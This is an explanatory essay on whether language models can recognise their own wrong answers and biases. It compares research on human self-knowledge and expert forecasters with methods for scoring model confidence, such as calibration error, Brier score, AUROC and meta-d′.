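# Whether an AI model can know which questions it gets wrong and what its biases are

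## What it means for a model to know its own errors and biases

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers by producing one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some of their answers are wrong, and users cannot easily tell which, because a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. The model itself might know which of its answers are probably wrong, which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, and in which direction its judgement is biased.

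Here, a model "knows" something about its errors if its reports or behaviour track those errors better than chance. This does not require an inner life. John McCarthy took a similar view in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), which describes a program's consciousness of self as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes.

The simplest report of this kind is a confidence, the probability a model gives or implies that its answer is right. A researcher can ask for it before or after the model answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, ask beforehand, because a confidence given afterwards may only show that the model can check an answer it has already produced.

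### Monitoring and control

In psychology, metacognition means judging one's own thinking and changing what one does as a result. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits the mind into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a list or searching for a name, and the meta-level keeps a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level starting, stopping or changing the work. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells you nothing about the other end of the line, so control needs monitoring to be of any use. Monitoring can exist without control, as in their example of a time traveller who sees everything but may not alter history.

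A student revising for an exam both monitors and controls her learning. She judges how well she knows each item, compares that with how well she wants to know it, and then either moves on or keeps studying it. If her monitoring is inaccurate, she controls her studying badly too. When Nelson and a colleague told people to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, the participants later recalled 49% of the items.

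Nelson and Narens treat a person as an imperfect instrument for measuring his or her own mind, so such reports can still be useful. A specialist in optics studies a telescope in the same way, to learn what it shows correctly and where it distorts, instead of taking the view through it as the truth, as an early astronomer did. This approach also suits language models, where a stated confidence is a measurement to check against the outcome.

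AI researchers have used the word "metacognition" more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition for language models and noted that many studies use the term when a model merely reviews and revises its output. A model that rewrites an answer on request exercises some control, but the rewriting alone does not show that it noticed anything wrong. According to the survey, it is still unclear how much metacognition models have, if any.

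### A single answer, a type of question, a bias

A teacher marking a stack of school essays gives one of them 62 and suspects that the mark is off. She also knows that she is poor at marking essays about poetry, where a second marker often disagrees with her, sometimes giving a higher mark and sometimes a lower one. And she knows that neat handwriting raises her marks by a few points.

Each of these has a counterpart in a language model. Doubt about the 62 corresponds to low confidence in a particular answer. The trouble with poetry corresponds to a correct estimate of how the model scores on a type of question defined before testing, such as tax law or mental arithmetic. The handwriting corresponds to a systematic bias, in which a feature that should make no difference, such as the order of the options or an opinion the user reveals, shifts the answer in a predictable direction. To know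 the bias, the model has to know both the feature and the direction of the shift.

A model can have one of these without the others. Suppose it gives 70% confidence on every question about tax law and gets 70% of them right. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy in tax law but does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Likewise, the teacher could correctly sense which of her marks are doubtful without noticing what those essays have in common. Her bias toward neat handwriting is probably the hardest for her to notice while marking, because a neat essay just seems better to her and does not feel like a difficult case.

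Random error is different from bias. Suppose an essay deserves 65. A teacher who marks it four times and gives 60, 63, 67 and 70 makes random errors, but her average is exactly right. A teacher who gives 70, 71, 69 and 70 has a bias of five points. Averaging more marks helps only the first teacher, although the second looks more dependable. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes unreliable AI systems, which produce wildly different outputs from similar inputs, from biased ones, which go wrong in a predictable direction.

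A language model's output consistency is how concentrated its answers to one question are on a single option, whether or not that option is right. A model that puts 97% of its probability on one wrong option out of four, and spreads the rest evenly, is highly consistent but will be right only one time in a hundred. Consistency is therefore decent evidence that a model is not guessing, but much weaker evidence that it is correct.

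Self-knowledge can also come from two sources. The teacher can notice herself hesitating as she writes the mark, or she can count how often the second marker overruled her in last year's records. Yax and colleagues, interpreting what ten models had learned from training to predict their own accuracy, call it first-person metacognition when a model judges itself by reading its own internal state, and third-person metacognition when it has learned from its track record as an observer would. Third-person knowledge gives the teacher no advantage over a colleague with the same records, who would reach the same conclusion about her marking. It may still be the better kind to have, and it is probably the only kind that works for the handwriting bias, since that bias doesn't make her hesitate.

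People may rely on the third-person route more than they think. Johnson and colleagues discuss the view that the mind is "flat", meaning that it has no hidden store of reasons for introspection to uncover. On that view, people explain their decisions much as a bystander would, by looking at the decision and inferring what could have caused it.

### Why a machine might do better than a person

A teacher who wants to find the errors and biases in her own marking cannot mark the same essay a thousand times, because she gets tired and remembers it by the third time. She also cannot mark a neat copy and a messy copy of it independently, as two strangers could, because she has already seen the essay when she marks the second copy.

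None of these problems arise with a language model. A researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the last. Multiple-choice questions don't need to be repeated, because researchers can read the probability of every option directly from the model and compute its accuracy and consistency exactly, as Yax and colleagues did. Software can log and score every answer. Researchers can give two copies of the model two versions of the same exam in parallel, one with the irrelevant feature and one without. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity from the model's internal activations, to detect information that never reaches the answer. The developer can then retrain the model on the results.

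In a mailing-list message (JMC, 1987), McCarthy observed that people can predict which problems will be hard for them. He wrote that programs would need the same ability and urged researchers to look for forms of self-observation beyond those that evolution has given us. In 1995 he added that some abilities humans lack had already proved feasible and useful in limited contexts. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) argued that programs can have "much greater powers of self-awareness than humans have" because a designer can let the program read every component of the machine's state and memory.

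The examples in those notes are close to the errors and biases discussed here. In one, a person realises that disliking a man is leading them to reject his proposal unfairly. In another, McCarthy would like SNARK, a theorem-proving program, to observe that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas. The notes also include a formula for a machine that knows it will not necessarily notice when its battery is low, perhaps because a sensor is broken. Such a machine knows about a gap in its own monitoring.

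Even in theory, it is hard for a program to prove that it does not know something. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, imagined a robot that stores its beliefs as sentences of logic. The robot can show that it knows a telephone number by deducing the number from its beliefs. To show that it does not know the number, it has to prove that no such deduction exists. Because everything follows from contradictory beliefs, this would also prove that its beliefs are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a theory of this sort cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore settled for proving that the number does not follow from the robot's beliefs if those beliefs are consistent. A language model that reports low confidence avoids this difficulty, but it gives an estimate rather than the proof McCarthy wanted.

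Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, discusses copying, which McCarthy's notes leave out. A digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, test them all at length, and delete those where the change was harmful or had no effect. It might remove biases the same way. For example, people asked to predict how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and a digital mind might be able to remove that habit. Sotala also discusses a theory that some human biases have social benefits. A person who overrates his chances of success may win allies by doing so, and a machine without that social history might never have acquired the bias.

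Sotala made most of this conditional on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Language models meet that condition only partly. They are easy to copy and routinely retrained, but retraining adjusts a vast number of internal values together, and nobody can read through those values and find the one that contains a bias. Language models also learn from human writing, so it would be surprising if they picked up none of our biases.

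### What counts against the machine

Most of the advantages above go first to whoever runs the tests. A developer with a million scored answers knows where the model is weak, but the model lacks that information until someone adds the results to its input or training.

People gain at least a rough record of their mistakes by living through them. Training a language model repeatedly adjusts its internal values so that its predictions improve slightly, but doesn't leave it with memories of which questions it got wrong. In use, the model works from those values and its context window, which holds the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. It has a journal like that of McCarthy's robot only if someone builds one. Yax and colleagues make the related point that third-person metacognition is limited by a model's exposure to its own behaviour.

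A model's training data includes a great deal of writing about AI, most of it about other models, since nobody can write about a system's weaknesses before the system exists. Schubert's *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* reports that Google's Gemini, when asked about its creation date, answered partly from the published history of language models since 2017. This is a single, harmless anecdote, but relying on such material would do more damage if a model attributed its predecessors' faults or strengths to itself, and models do misjudge what they can do.

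McCarthy's claim about readable internal states is also less secure than he made it sound. His logical robot stored beliefs as sentences, so reading its state meant reading facts. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and having access to them doesn't mean knowing what they represent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents experiments suggesting that models have some ability to recognise which concepts their activations represent. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes this on the ground that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual, which falls short of monitoring their own states.

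Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, judge that AI systems particularly struggle with metacognition. They say that models invent answers when they should admit ignorance, and have a poor grasp of their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. They suggest this is partly because a model generates text one piece at a time without explicitly planning ahead. The studies they cite for these failings date from 2024, and models that write out long reasoning before answering have more room to plan and check than this explanation implies.

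The group is undecided on whether machines could surpass humans at metacognition. Human metacognition evolved to save scarce mental effort, and many of our biases may be side effects of that saving, so a machine with spare computing power might rationally check itself far more than people do. But computing power also costs money, and rules of thumb help machines for the same reasons they help people. The group's open questions include "Might AI wisdom exceed human wisdom? If so, how would we humans know?"

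Wisdom is hard to score because wise decisions come without an answer key. A model's knowledge of its own errors is easier to score, because a researcher can ask it to predict which of its answers are wrong, compare the predictions with the key, and give people the same task. A researcher can detect a bias without a key. If the same essay gets 65 in messy handwriting and 70 in neat handwriting, at least one of those marks is wrong. A model's account of its own failings is much harder to check when there is no key and nobody has thought of the feature that biases its answers.

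## How well people know their own errors and biases

Judging whether a model knows itself better than people know themselves requires a measure of human self-knowledge. Psychologists have mostly measured this by asking people to rate an ability or guess their score on a test, then comparing the answer with their actual performance. People know something about their abilities, and a few experts know a good deal about the uncertainty of their own forecasts, but people know much less about their biases.

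### Rating one's own ability

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The studies covered more than 330,000 people (Iowa State University, 2014). The average correlation between self-rating and performance was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

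With a correlation of 0.29, self-ratings predict scores only weakly. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, then of two students, the one who rates her own maths higher will score higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A student who rates herself above 90% of her classmates should expect to score above about 64% of them. Self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation).

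The correlation between how people rate their ability and how they perform varies a lot between abilities. It was 0.63 for competence in a foreign language and 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions. Zell and Krizan think that feedback explains much of this gap. Someone who speaks bad French in Paris finds out at once, but someone who believes a friend's lie may never find out. This explanation is plausible, but each figure comes from a single meta-analysis, and the abilities also differ in other ways, such as how easily they can be measured. Language tests, for instance, have clear right answers.

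People also seemed to judge themselves more accurately when the question was narrow. The correlation was 0.28 when they rated a specific ability and 0.18 when they rated a general one, and it was higher for simple tasks (0.32) than for complex ones (0.20). Taking the test first made almost no difference. The correlation was 0.27 for people who rated themselves beforehand and 0.29 for those who did so afterwards, even though the second group had just had the chance to notice how it went. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinion of themselves affects how hard the test feels. They didn't test whether the differences between these averages were statistically significant, so the smaller ones may be due to chance.

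The correlation also cannot reveal bias in the ratings, because it would stay the same if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. And because it compares people with each other, it doesn't measure whether someone knows her own weak topics. A student may be poor at judging whether she is better at maths than her neighbour, yet know that she is worse at algebra than at geometry. Knowing her weak topics is the closer counterpart to a model knowing which types of question it tends to get wrong.

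### Whether the least skilled are the least aware

The best-known claim about human self-knowledge is that incompetent people don't know they are incompetent. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested this in four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In one, students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how well their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The others tested grammar and logic. Across the tests, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

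On a 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter of the class got 9.6 questions right on average but thought they had got 14.2, while the top quarter got 16.9 and thought they had got 14.0. The average guess for the whole class, 13.3, was close to the average score of 12.9 because the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out.

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people need the same skill to give a right answer and to recognise one. Somebody who can't write a grammatical sentence also can't spot an ungrammatical one. To test this, they asked students from the top and bottom quarters to mark five classmates' grammar tests. The bottom quarter marked less accurately and did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better work than their own. The top quarter raised theirs. They had underrated their rank because they misjudged other people, assuming that their classmates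 had done about as well as they had.

In the last study, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles, and a random half then received a short lesson in how to solve them. The weakest students who got the lesson lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had already solved from 5.3 to 1.0, which was close to the truth. Weak students who did not get the lesson raised their estimates slightly. This is good evidence that learning a subject helps people see their old mistakes in it. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because the students had learned the correct method and could use it to check their own answers as they would anyone else's.

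All the comparisons between quarters are open to a statistical objection based on regression to the mean. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom quarter includes people who had a bad day, and their self-ratings will look too high even if they know their usual level exactly. McIntosh and Della Sala argued in The Psychologist that such studies "double-dip" by using one test both to sort people by skill and to judge their self-ratings.

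Kruger and Dunning replied that regression to the mean should produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the bottom quarter was much further off than the top. But people also tend to think they are better than average, and the two effects together can produce this uneven pattern. If every student guessed the 65th percentile regardless of ability, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overrate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 22. The actual figures on the 20-question logic test were 50 and 18, so students who all knew equally little about themselves could have produced nearly the same graph.

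*The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) used two tests that avoid this problem. If low scorers have less insight into their ability, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the line relating self-rating to ability, and that line should bend. The study found neither pattern among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and then took a reasoning test. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) objected that this result probably reflects how the original study recoded people's answers.

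*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 3,500 people each and compared two explanations. In the first, everyone is equally poor at telling which of their answers are right, so they rely on a prior belief about their ability, which pulls every estimate toward the middle. In the second, low scorers are also worse than high scorers at telling which of their answers are right. The second explanation fitted modestly better in both studies. In the fitted model for grammar, the chance of misjudging whether an answer was right fell from 45% for someone who got everything wrong to 35% for someone with a perfect score. In logic, it fell from 50%, which is the same as guessing, to 35%.

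Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, measured the size of the effect in what appear to be the same data. It added at most 7 to 9 percentile points of overestimation, and only for about 0.2% of participants, all of whom had scored no better than chance. His conclusion is compatible with that of Jansen and colleagues, since a sample of 3,500 can reveal a difference too small to matter for most people. People also seem to know their limits in some subjects. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reported that people who know little about politics generally admit it.

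Low scorers overrate themselves mainly because nearly everyone guesses that they are average or somewhat better. High scorers' poor judgment of their own answers may be more useful for a comparison with AI models. In Jansen's fitted model, even a person with a perfect score would misjudge about a third of their answers.

### Experts who see their results

Weather forecasters do far better. The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results for rain and temperature and concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. They are well calibrated, meaning that when they call rain 30% likely, it rains about 30% of the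 time.

Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked two experienced forecasters in Denver for a range of temperatures that had a 50% chance of containing the next high or low, and another that had a 75% chance. The forecasters were well calibrated, as the temperature fell inside the ranges about as often as it should have. Their ranges were also much narrower than those calculated from past climate records, so the forecasters knew something about the particular day. Calibration alone wouldn't have shown this, because anyone could be calibrated about rain by giving its long-run frequency every day.

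Two other forecasters in the same office were instead given ranges of a fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and supplied the probability. Their probabilities were considerably too high on average. Only two people used each method, so individual differences could explain part of the gap, but it suggests that even experts may look calibrated or overconfident depending on how the question is asked.

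Weather forecasters may be well calibrated because they get prompt feedback, learning by the next day whether it rained. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in a 1981 review whose abstract appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), also note that forecasters typically have years of practice at giving probabilities. This doesn't prove that feedback is the cause, because forecasters also have good data and answer nearly the same question every day. Murphy and Winkler listed forecasters' use of feedback among the topics that still needed experiments. Other people who forecast for a living or in a contest can also be well calibrated. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of participants were overconfident by only about 3%.

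Skill at giving probabilities may not carry over to other questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better probabilities and found modest improvement on several related tasks but none on two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some of the tasks. Professional forecasters can also make mistakes when a question is slightly unfamiliar. Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The chance for the whole area can't be lower than the chance at one gauge inside it, yet the forecasters gave a lower one in about 8% of cases.

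### Noticing one's own biases

A forecaster who is too sure of rain soon finds out when it stays dry, but a person with a systematic bias usually gets no such correction. Human self-knowledge looks worst for these biases.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described several common biases to Stanford students and asked how susceptible they and the average American were to each. The students rated themselves as less susceptible. In another study, students compared themselves with their peers on various qualities, then read that most people rate themselves too favourably when they do this. Only about a quarter accepted that they had done so. Zell and Krizan, drawing on later work by Pronin, also write that people can spot biased judgement in others but largely miss it in themselves.

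These ratings can't show which students are wrong, because some people really are less biased than average. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) asked people about the biases and also tested them for several. People who did not claim to be less biased than others were no better at avoiding the biases. Cognitive ability didn't reduce the blind spot either, and the more able participants had, if anything, slightly larger ones. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) later built a questionnaire to measure the blind spot and found it largely independent of intelligence, so it is safer to conclude that intelligence doesn't help than that it makes the blind spot worse.

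People also misreport what influenced a particular decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

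Smith and Miller (1978) objected that experiments of this kind hide the cause from participants. Each shopper saw the stockings in only one arrangement, and could have learned that position mattered only by comparing it with other arrangements or with other shoppers' choices. This is a fair point, and it makes the shoppers' failure to mention position quite forgivable. But it doesn't excuse them for denying that position had affected them, since they could have said they didn't know.

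Confidence offers little help in finding such a bias. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) biased what people saw. One way they did this was adaptation, in which looking at one image for a while changes how the next one appears. People's confidence shifted with their perception. They were confident when they would have given the same answer again, whether or not it was correct, and unsure when the image looked ambiguous to them.

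After training language models to predict their own accuracy, Yax and colleagues found a possible parallel to Caziot and Mamassian's result. On topics unlike those in the training data, the models' confidence followed the consistency of their outputs more closely than it followed accuracy. The cause may well be different, because Caziot and Mamassian studied simple visual judgements and Yax and colleagues studied factual questions.

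### People and models on the same questions

Few studies have asked people and language models for their confidence on the same questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash and colleagues, 2025) did so with ChatGPT, Gemini and two versions of Claude. The tasks included trivia and identifying hand-drawn sketches, and both people and models estimated their performance before and after attempting them. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), the models' predictions in that study were typically at least as accurate as people's.

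The models did less well at learning from the attempt. On average, Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches. A person would probably have noticed doing so badly, but Gemini afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14, more than it had predicted beforehand. According to Barkan and colleagues, many of the models Cash and colleagues tested were more overconfident after answering than before.

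People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions and found that their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. But the study took the human pattern from earlier psychology research and did not give people the same questions, so differences in the questions or instructions could account for some of the contrast.

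These results are also dated. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 all came out in 2024, and AI companies have since released several generations of stronger models. The two studies show that models could already judge their own accuracy better than ordinary people on some tasks. They don't show how well current models do, and neither study compared models with people who had years of feedback on their confidence.

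### What a fair comparison has to specify

A claim that a model's self-knowledge is "beyond human" should specify which humans. Cornell students averaged 13.3 out of 20 on Kruger and Dunning's grammar test, while Jansen's online participants averaged 10.2 on a close copy. The two groups also misjudged their own scores by different amounts. A model might easily judge its own accuracy better than either group but worse than the Denver forecasters. The average person and the best-informed expert are both reasonable standards, but meeting one is little evidence of meeting the other.

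Researchers comparing models with people should also report how much feedback each had. Yax and colleagues trained some of their models on roughly 100,000 questions for which the models' accuracy was known. Nobody has given a human volunteer that much practice. If such a model beats untrained people, the feedback may explain the difference. To find out whether the model is better at using feedback, researchers have to give people some too. The unequal practice doesn't matter if they only want to know which of the two to trust, but they should still mention it.

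Comparing a model with people requires separate human results for confidence in single answers, knowledge of weak question types and knowledge of biases, because people can be good at one and poor at another. For biases, researchers could show half of a group the stockings in one order and half in the reverse order, then ask everyone to predict how far the order would shift the group's choices. A model could make the same prediction about its own choices. People do so badly at this that a model could match them and still know very little about its own biases.

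Using the same measure for people and models is just as important. Zell and Krizan's correlation of 0.29 describes whether people who rate themselves higher perform better than other people, so it can't be compared with a model's discrimination, which is whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers should preferably measure both discrimination and calibration in people and models. They should also ask both in the same way and at the same point, before or after answering, since the Denver experiment suggests that wording alone may change the result. Asking for the number of right answers is better than asking for a rank, because estimating a rank also requires knowing how everyone else did.

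Even a careful comparison of people and models can mislead if the questions are much easier for one than for the other. Suppose a model gets 95% of the questions right and people get 55%. The model can look well calibrated by saying "95%" every time, while the people have to sort a large number of wrong answers from right ones. One remedy is to give the model and the people different questions, chosen so that both get about the same share right. Another is to use the same questions and report accuracy next to every confidence score. The comparison might then support a modest claim, such as that a particular model separates its right and wrong trivia answers better than online volunteers do when neither gets feedback.

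## Scoring a model's confidence in single answers

The simplest test of whether a model knows which of its answers are wrong needs only a set of questions with known answers. A researcher asks the model each question in a new conversation and has it give an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researcher then records that probability with a 1 if the answer is right or a 0 if it is wrong.

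In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) ran a test much like this on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They showed the models one sentence at a time and asked a question with two possible answers, such as whether the sentence came from speech or from writing. In the same reply, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences on one task and 10,000 on each of two others. A test needs many questions because it compares right answers with wrong ones, and an accurate model gives few wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, a model gives only ten wrong answers in 200 questions.

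### Before or after the answer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) shows one way to get a model's confidence before it answers. It pairs each question with a separate prompt, "Do you know the answer to the following question?", and compares the yes or no with whether the model's actual answer was right. Getting the confidence in advance can help avoid long attempts that would probably fail.

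Asking in advance takes two queries per question and leaves it unclear which answer the confidence is about. If a model gets a question right on six attempts out of ten, the correct confidence to state in advance is 60%, but any single attempt will make that look too high or too low. The researcher should therefore compare the confidence with the share of right answers over several attempts, or use enough questions for chance differences to average out.

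Getting a model's confidence in advance is also harder if the model reasons in writing before it replies, because it can solve the question in that reasoning and only then report its confidence. To rule this out, the researcher has to turn the reasoning off, limit its length or read it.

When a model states its confidence after answering, that confidence applies to one specific answer, and the model can give both in a single reply. The confidence also reflects any checking the model does after answering, which helps a user decide whether to trust the answer.

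### Four ways to get a confidence

Asking a model to rate its confidence as a number is easy and works with any chatbot. But the model generates the number like the rest of its text, so the number may reflect how people write about confidence more than the chance of an error. Models also use the scale unevenly. On some tasks, Mistral's model gave nearly all its ratings at just two points of a five-point scale. Two points can still separate right answers from wrong ones, but they can't show finer differences in confidence. Servajean and Servajean cite work in which changing the number of points on the scale, for example from 0–10 to 0–20, changed how informative the ratings were.

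A researcher can read the probability that a model assigns to its answer instead of asking the model how confident it is. For a multiple-choice question, one query gives an exact figure for every option. The main obstacle is that companies that sell the use of their models often withhold these probabilities. Open questions are harder to score because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but have separate probabilities, so each wording can get a low probability even when the model is certain of the fact. Written reasoning can instead push the probability up. Once a model's reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the model will give B a probability near 100% in its final line, however weak the reasoning was. A model's stated confidence can differ from these probabilities, so a result for one shouldn't be reported as a result for the other.

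Another option is to ask the same question, say, 20 times and take the share of answers that match the most common one. This needs no special access, and it can reveal doubt that a single attempt would not show, because the model's reasoning may lead to different answers on different attempts. However, it takes 20 times as much computation, and for open questions someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Even with 20 attempts, the estimate is rough. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, the measured share will often be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

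The bigger problem with repeated sampling is that it measures consistency, so a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer 20 times and get a high confidence score. It's also debatable whether agreement between answers counts as the model's own knowledge, because the researcher counts the matching answers and the model generates each one without access to the others.

Finally, the researcher can let the model pass on a question. This is close to ordinary use, where someone asking about a drug dose would rather read "I don't know" than a wrong number. It also takes little compute, but it gives only one bit of information per question, and that bit depends on how the model weighs a wrong answer against no answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a pass scores zero. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then gains 2*p* − 1 points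 on average by answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, it should answer only above 75%. If a wrong answer scores zero, it should always guess, which is why Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, subtracts a point for each wrong answer in its test of factual knowledge. A model that isn't told the scoring rule has to choose its own threshold, and the researcher can't tell too low a threshold from poor self-knowledge.

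### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 70–80%, and finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. The calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size, and a perfect score is zero. The result depends partly on how wide the groups are, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one group cancel out.

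The Brier score can be computed without grouping answers. For each answer, the researcher subtracts the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the model's confidence and squares the result, then averages the squares over all answers. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The Type-2 AUROC uses only the order of a model's confidences, not their size. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about the model's own answer, while the answer itself is a type 1 judgement. The researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong one, and the score is the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% to three right answers, and 80% and 50% to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence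 in four of the six pairs, the same confidence in one and the lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

These scores can differ widely, as two hypothetical models show. Both are right 80% of the time. One always states 80% confidence, while the other states 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

| | Always says 80% | Says 99% when right, 90% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
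| Average confidence | 80% | 97% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The model that always gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The other model is badly overconfident, but anyone who learned how its confidence differs between right and wrong answers could pick out every mistake. Their Brier scores are almost equal because the score combines calibration and discrimination, and each model is perfect at one and very poor at the other. A single Brier score therefore can't show which problem a model has.

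The overconfident model is much easier to fix. With a few hundred marked answers, a developer could find that the model is right when it gives 99% confidence and wrong when it gives 90%, and relabel those scores as 100% and 0%. Relabelling can't help a model that gives the same confidence for every answer. If only one number can be reported, AUROC is usually the better measure of self-knowledge, but users who see the raw percentages still need them to be calibrated.

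### Comparing models of different accuracy

All three scores are hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and whose confidence is always 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than the 0.16 of a model that is right 80% of the time and whose confidence is always 80%, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration error is also easier to keep low when accuracy is high, since a model that is right 99% of the time can't be overconfident by more than one percentage point on average.

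AUROC depends on accuracy. When a two-choice task is hard for a model, many of its right answers are lucky guesses, and nothing distinguishes them from unlucky ones. The few mistakes a model makes on an easy task are mostly on borderline cases, where the evidence was visibly weak. A more accurate model will therefore have a higher AUROC than a less accurate one, even if both make full use of their evidence.

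Psychologists deal with this using meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), and Servajean and Servajean argue that AI researchers should use it whenever they can. It builds on d′, a measure of ordinary accuracy. When a model has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative, the theory behind d′ assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence on a single scale. Positive sentences tend to fall higher on the scale than negative ones, and both groups form bell curves of equal width. The model says "positive" when the evidence is above some cutoff. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

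To calculate d′, the researcher takes the share of positive sentences that the model called positive and the share of negative sentences that it called positive, converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve, and subtracts the second position from the first. If the shares are 84% and 16%, the positions are about 1 and −1, and d′ is about 2.

An ideal rater would base confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cutoff. For any d′, the theory predicts how such a rater's confidence would be spread over right and wrong answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal rater would have needed to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence reflected all the evidence behind its answers, and a ratio of 0 means it reflected none.

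Under these assumptions, and with no bias toward either answer, an ideal rater has an AUROC of only about 0.66 at 69% accuracy, about 0.80 at 84%, and about 0.90 at 93%. A model with 93% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 therefore fails to use about a third of its evidence when rating its confidence (d′ is 3 but meta-d′ is about 2). A model with 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66 uses all of its evidence, even though its AUROC is lower.

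The experiments with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral show the same effect in real models. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison where both the model and the task differed, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. When different models did the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed. AUROC is more likely to mislead when comparing one model's scores on different tasks or question types. For example, GPT-5's AUROC varied significantly between tasks while its M-ratio did not.

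All the M-ratios fell between about 0.65 and 0.90, so the three models' confidence carried a good deal of information about their errors but was never ideal. These results come from simple judgements about sentences, so they are weak evidence about a model's confidence in a legal argument or a long calculation.

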